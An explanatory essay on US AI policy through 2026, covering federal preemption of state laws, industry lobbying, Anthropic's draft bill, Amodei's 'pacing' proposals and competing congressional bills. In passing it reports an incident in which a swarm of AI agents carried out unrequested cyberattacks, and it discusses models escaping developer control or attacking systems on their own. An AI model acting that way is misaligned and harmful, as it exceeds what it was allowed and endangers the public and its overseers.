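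When Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far "as I have learned more about how the world works". Asked about voluntary evaluations, he called outside testers a critical part of OpenAI's process. In 2023 he had wanted the tests to be compulsory.

Altman's statements at the two hearings can just about be reconciled, because Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed system and the 2023 proposal covered only models above a high threshold. But Altman did not draw that distinction himself or say that he still wanted licences for the most dangerous models. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the later hearing was about competition with China, which explains his emphasis but not his use of the word "disastrous".

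Microsoft had backed licensing in 2023 too, but Brad Smith now agreed with Altman and warned that approval requirements "would really slow innovation". Later in the hearing, though, Smith said the federal government should lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews".

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming asked what effect a patchwork of state rules would have. Altman said it would be "quite bad" and that he could hardly imagine complying with fifty sets of regulation. He said one light-touch federal framework would be fine. Cruz ended the hearing by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI rules, or some other form of preemption. Altman was not sure what a learning period meant, but said a single federal approach "sounds great to me".

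### What preemption does to a state law

Those two ideas can have very different results. Suppose a state gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, as California now does, and a developer discovers one on 1 March. The 30-day federal deadline below is hypothetical.

| What Congress passes | The state's 15-day rule | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| A bare moratorium on state laws | Stays on the books, but the state cannot enforce it | Nothing |
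| Preemption with a 30-day federal standard | No longer applies | File one federal report by 31 March |
| A 30-day federal minimum that states may exceed | Still applies | Report to the state by 16 March and to the federal government by 31 March |

If a state required a company to publish a safety plan, a moratorium would let the company take the plan down. Under a federal standard, the company would have to publish whatever Congress required, and under a federal minimum, it would also have to include anything extra the state required.

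Preemption with a standard doesn't have to weaken the rules. If Congress chose 72 hours instead of 30 days, companies in California would face a tighter deadline. A federal minimum is the safest choice for anyone who expects Congress to set a weak standard, but it does little to address the labs' complaint about many different rules.

### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans chose the bare moratorium in May 2025, when they added a clause to that year's tax and spending bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models and systems. The clause exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else, so a state could still have prosecuted a fraud committed with a chatbot. The House passed the bill by one vote on 22 May.

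Most of the large companies favored the moratorium. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. OpenAI's public position was vaguer, as Altman's answer to Cruz suggests. Anthropic opposed the moratorium.

Amodei argued against a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the New York Times on 5 June. He understood the worry about inconsistent state laws and competition with China, but called the ban "far too blunt an instrument". AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, he wrote, and its effects in ten years were unpredictable. He warned that without a federal plan, a ban would leave states unable to act and no national policy to protect people. He wanted Congress to make frontier developers publish how they test their models and how they reduce the risks. He accepted that a federal standard of that kind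 could preempt state laws, provided Congress wrote it first.

Supporters of the moratorium replied that they also wanted a federal framework, and that states would do damage while Congress worked on it. Cruz's model was the early internet. He credited the 1990s boom to light regulation and a federal moratorium on internet taxes (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). But stopping states from taxing internet access is a much smaller step than stopping them from regulating the safety of a technology.

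Congress's record on privacy supports the critics' argument. It has never passed a comprehensive privacy law, despite years of trying. Smith told the May hearing that, as a result, most American companies of any size follow Europe's rules at home because it is more efficient. He concluded that the United States could not influence other countries' rules by doing nothing. If Congress had blocked the states and then failed to agree on AI, as it has on privacy, the ten years could easily have passed without an American standard.

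In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with him on a five-year version and then abandoned it. She said Congress should not block the states from protecting their citizens until it had passed protections of its own. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom and Trump's order

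With no federal law coming, OpenAI sought something similar from California. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, the company wrote to Governor Newsom asking the state to harmonise its rules with those of other governments. Under its proposal, California would treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with the federal government's testing centre.

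This was a more serious offer than a moratorium, since companies would still have had to meet a standard. It also clearly would have benefited OpenAI, which already worked with the federal centre and had said it would sign the European code. California would have given up some control over what companies had to do, because a federal agreement is voluntary and its terms can change without the state's consent. Newsom signed SB 53 in September without that general exemption.

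Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband funding. Finally, he asked officials to draft a federal framework for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety and some other subjects.

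An order like this can threaten a state law but cannot repeal it. Lehane had acknowledged this in a March footnote, writing that preemption "will require an act of Congress". SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order.

### Money for the campaign

Both sides also began spending on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours a national framework over a patchwork of state laws, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its two largest backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025. One of the network's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act.

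The Brockmans gave their own money, and OpenAI told its staff in February 2026 that the company would not fund such groups. The distinction matters legally, and it means Leading the Future does not speak for OpenAI. Still, the $25 million came from OpenAI's president and was spent on a policy OpenAI has asked for, so it is hard to treat it as unrelated to the company's interests.

By February 2026, Meta had put $65 million of corporate money into its own political groups, which back state candidates friendly to the AI industry. That month, Anthropic also used corporate money, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group run by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Public First Action supports candidates who want AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger protections. Anthropic's gift was less than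 a sixth of what Leading the Future said it had raised.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Eight months later, Anthropic itself came under attack over preemption. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would have overridden some state AI laws. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), said it represented the proposals in the framework the company published in June.

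Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each lab and its models. The lab could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Rijo (2026) reported in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that officials would need a court order, which would last 45 days. The June framework had listed that step only as an option.

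"Imminent" could be a hard test to meet. An evaluator may well find that a model can guide someone through making a pathogen long before anybody tries it. If judges considered the danger imminent only once an attacker had started work, the government would usually act too late.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He thought the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was, and feared that passing it would end the political chance of passing anything stronger. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, Anthropic's draft contained a federal standard, as Amodei had said preemption should, but the critics thought the standard was too weak to justify overriding state laws.

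Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional staff had wanted to see what the June framework would look like as a bill. He said the company had shared the text with only a few offices and that it left out some things Anthropic would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft need not contain everything its author wants, but objected to offering Congress such a weak starting point as late as September. Politicians rarely make a bill tougher than the version a leading company has already said it would accept.

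Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic called the bill's wording on preempting state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

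## The 2026 case for binding rules and slower AI development

In June 2026 Amodei wanted a law requiring developers to test their strongest models. On 12 September he went further and asked the whole industry to slow down. Puel (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had still thought slowing down was essentially impossible, because autocracies would keep going if democracies slowed.

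### Two reasons and three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because models were getting better at helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, people have less time to check each one. Amodei thought the process could become too fast for anyone to understand and control the results.

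His other reason was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. It did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet. He did not show how he arrived at that timeframe.

He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

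1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab would give a team of outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of other labs.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law stands in the way.
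3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side is complying.

The evaluators matter most at the start, because a lab has little reason to follow a limit on progress if it can't tell whether its rivals are following it too.

Amodei insisted that pacing does not mean stopping model training. Companies would take longer to make each model safe and would have outsiders confirm that they had done so.

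Amodei also explained why he had not wanted this in 2023, when the open letter called for a pause. He argued that nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment (whether they reliably do what people intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to study, and he believed that spending even an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

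This is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about a delay's other purposes. Amodei also said, for example, that slowing down would give the public more time to deliberate about AI, but that would have been just as true in 2023.

### Altman's reply, and whether a slowdown is legal

Altman backed the essay the day it came out and gave a fuller answer two days later. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman welcomed "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI". But he did not think companies needed to wait for legislation or an antitrust waiver before starting.

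Altman wrote that older company policies, including responsible scaling policies, focused on the release of finished models and missed what happens during development. OpenAI now writes a safety case before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for what its developer plans to do with it. Writing one before training is difficult because the model does not exist yet, so the evidence has to come from earlier or smaller models.

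In 2023, Altman also preferred safety standards to a pause, but at that time he wanted a regulator with the power to refuse approval. Without one, OpenAI can write a safety case, judge it sufficient and continue its work.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, recalled that Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed with Amodei within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, described Hassabis's support as more cautious than Altman's or Musk's.

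Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Anthropic can delay a model on its own without breaking this rule, but if it and OpenAI agree to delay, a court may see a conspiracy to keep a better product off the market. A waiver would give them the government's permission to coordinate for safety.

The legal risk was real. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued those four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. (SpaceXAI is Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX.) Public praise for an essay seems weak evidence of a conspiracy, but the suit came within a week, before the companies had announced any joint limit.

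Altman is right that a lab can write safety cases without asking its rivals, and it can also delay its own models. But it cannot easily stay slow for long on its own while others catch up, and a joint limit is the part of Amodei's plan that faces the greatest legal obstacles.

### A reluctant Congress and a voluntary accord

Congress moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September, including one that would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI.

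The Senate had bolder proposals but no timetable for voting on them. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed Kennedy's bill alongside a safety bill from Hawley and a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. Senators said none of these measures was advancing. Hawley and Blumenthal, who had both questioned Altman in 2023, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

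The White House was hostile at first. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 29 September, he brought the heads of the leading companies to the White House to sign an accord on what he calls "super intelligence".

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies signed and that the accord is voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* put Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting. The companies promised four layers of oversight:

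- internal controls;
- internal audits;
- external audits;
- scrutiny by the company's board.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the meeting that the public needed to be confident that the technology works as intended. Meta and Nvidia could accept the four commitments because none of them limits how fast a company may improve its models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

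External audits partly achieve Amodei's first step, and he welcomed the accord for that reason. The White House was also considering whether to make the accord legally binding. By early December its new AI task force, the SI Force, had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

### Five principles for a federal law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what he thought a law should contain. He named five elements:

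1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test frontier models. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, after a defined administrative process.
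3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic had offered voluntarily would become a legal duty for every frontier lab.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing.** The government would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

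The power to block would cover training and internal use as well as commercial releases. A lab can use a new model in its own research before any customer sees it, so a law that governs only releases would do little about AI that speeds up AI research.

The speed limit is the newest of the five. Under a 60-day wait, for example, a lab that finished a much stronger model on 1 March could not use it to help build the next one until 30 April. Researchers could spend those weeks looking for faults in the model. Amodei accepted that AI already does a lot of mundane work inside labs, such as writing code to filter data. He wanted to stop well short of models building their own successors without any human involvement or understanding.

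Amodei also took a firmer line on state laws than Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which Hashim had criticised six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quoted him saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also did not want compliance with the new law to shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of the leaked bill, strongly agreed with him on both points.

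OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two wanted labs to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

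In 2023 OpenAI had suggested a yearly limit on how much capability could grow. A limit on the level of capability, unlike one on growth, would let labs race towards it at full speed. The required safeguards would slow them only if the safeguards took longer to build than the models. An agreement between labs on how capable their products may become also looks rather like the coordination Amodei wanted a waiver for.

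### The bills in Congress

Within days, Congress had proposals that matched much of what Amodei wanted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main ones on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
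|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| What a developer must do | Undergo evaluation; no binding federal safety standards | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Meet government safety standards |
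| Limits on the growth of capabilities | Not directly | Not directly | Yes, if the regulator sets them |

The MONITOR Act is a licensing law of the kind Altman requested in 2023. Hashim and colleagues thought it would effectively formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's principles. It would let the Commerce Department's AI centre limit how fast a company's models improve, or limit the inputs to their development, and require meaningful human oversight. These powers would be enough to ban fully automated AI research.

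Each lab still has reason to object to something in these bills. The draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, whereas Amodei wants a company to be liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a well-tested model broke into a hospital's computers by itself, the developer might be liable under the draft but not under Amodei's rule. OpenAI has asked for "consistent" federal requirements, but all three bills would let states add stricter ones. A lab can therefore support "a federal framework" without supporting any of these bills.

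Timing is the draft's biggest weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Amodei's timeline of six to twelve months for a swarm that could take over the internet ends in September 2027.

### What a six-week delay buys

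Amodei announced that Anthropic, without waiting for a law, had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy the model. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if it had not made enough progress on safety by January.

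Parekh listed the other voluntary measures, which Amodei called experiments. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of the dozens already moved. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

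Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, which supports the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down.

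At double speed, a lab makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 104 weeks. If it stopped all work for six weeks that year, it would still make 92 weeks' worth. Anthropic did not stop all work, since its research continued during the delay.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project tried to model how much these measures would slow AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported a median estimate that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thought this slightly too low. The estimated effects of waiting periods were larger. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay it by about two months. These are medians from very wide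 distributions, so the ranking is more useful than the figures.

The pretraining delay does very little to slow AI by this estimate, but it may still be worthwhile. Six weeks of better security could prevent a theft, and Lifland also saw value in practising a waiting period before a law requires one.

Lifland disagreed more fundamentally with Amodei about how much time is necessary. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a deal with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he wanted the US to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

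Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, would give up great benefits, and is unnecessary because companies can build AI safely. But he hoped for an extra year or two, and he puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. The United States could not slow down by that much alone without giving up its lead. It would have to hold China back, as Amodei wants to do with tighter controls on chip exports, or get China to agree to slow down too. If it needed China's agreement, global coordination could not be left until last.

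### Should the companies set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry decide how to respond. He thought all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that became inconvenient. He also wrote that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

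Karpf's most specific criticism concerned the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, but an evaluator invited by Anthropic has no such power. Evaluators who earn much less than the engineers they work beside will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and if Anthropic pays them just as well, they depend on the company they are judging. Karpf compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

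Amodei had partly answered this in his September essay, which called on governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for other labs. His November principles address more of it. Under them, the government would test models or license the testers, and could stop a model over the company's objections, so Anthropic would not set its own pace. But the principles don't settle who pays the evaluators, and the leading company would still have had a large part in designing the rules.

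Share prices give Karpf's argument some support. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News. Shares move for many reasons, but investors do not seem to have regarded the delay as much of a sacrifice.

METR's work at Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of voluntary access. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. But in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may well be a good reason, but without a law, the company decides how much of the evidence the public sees.
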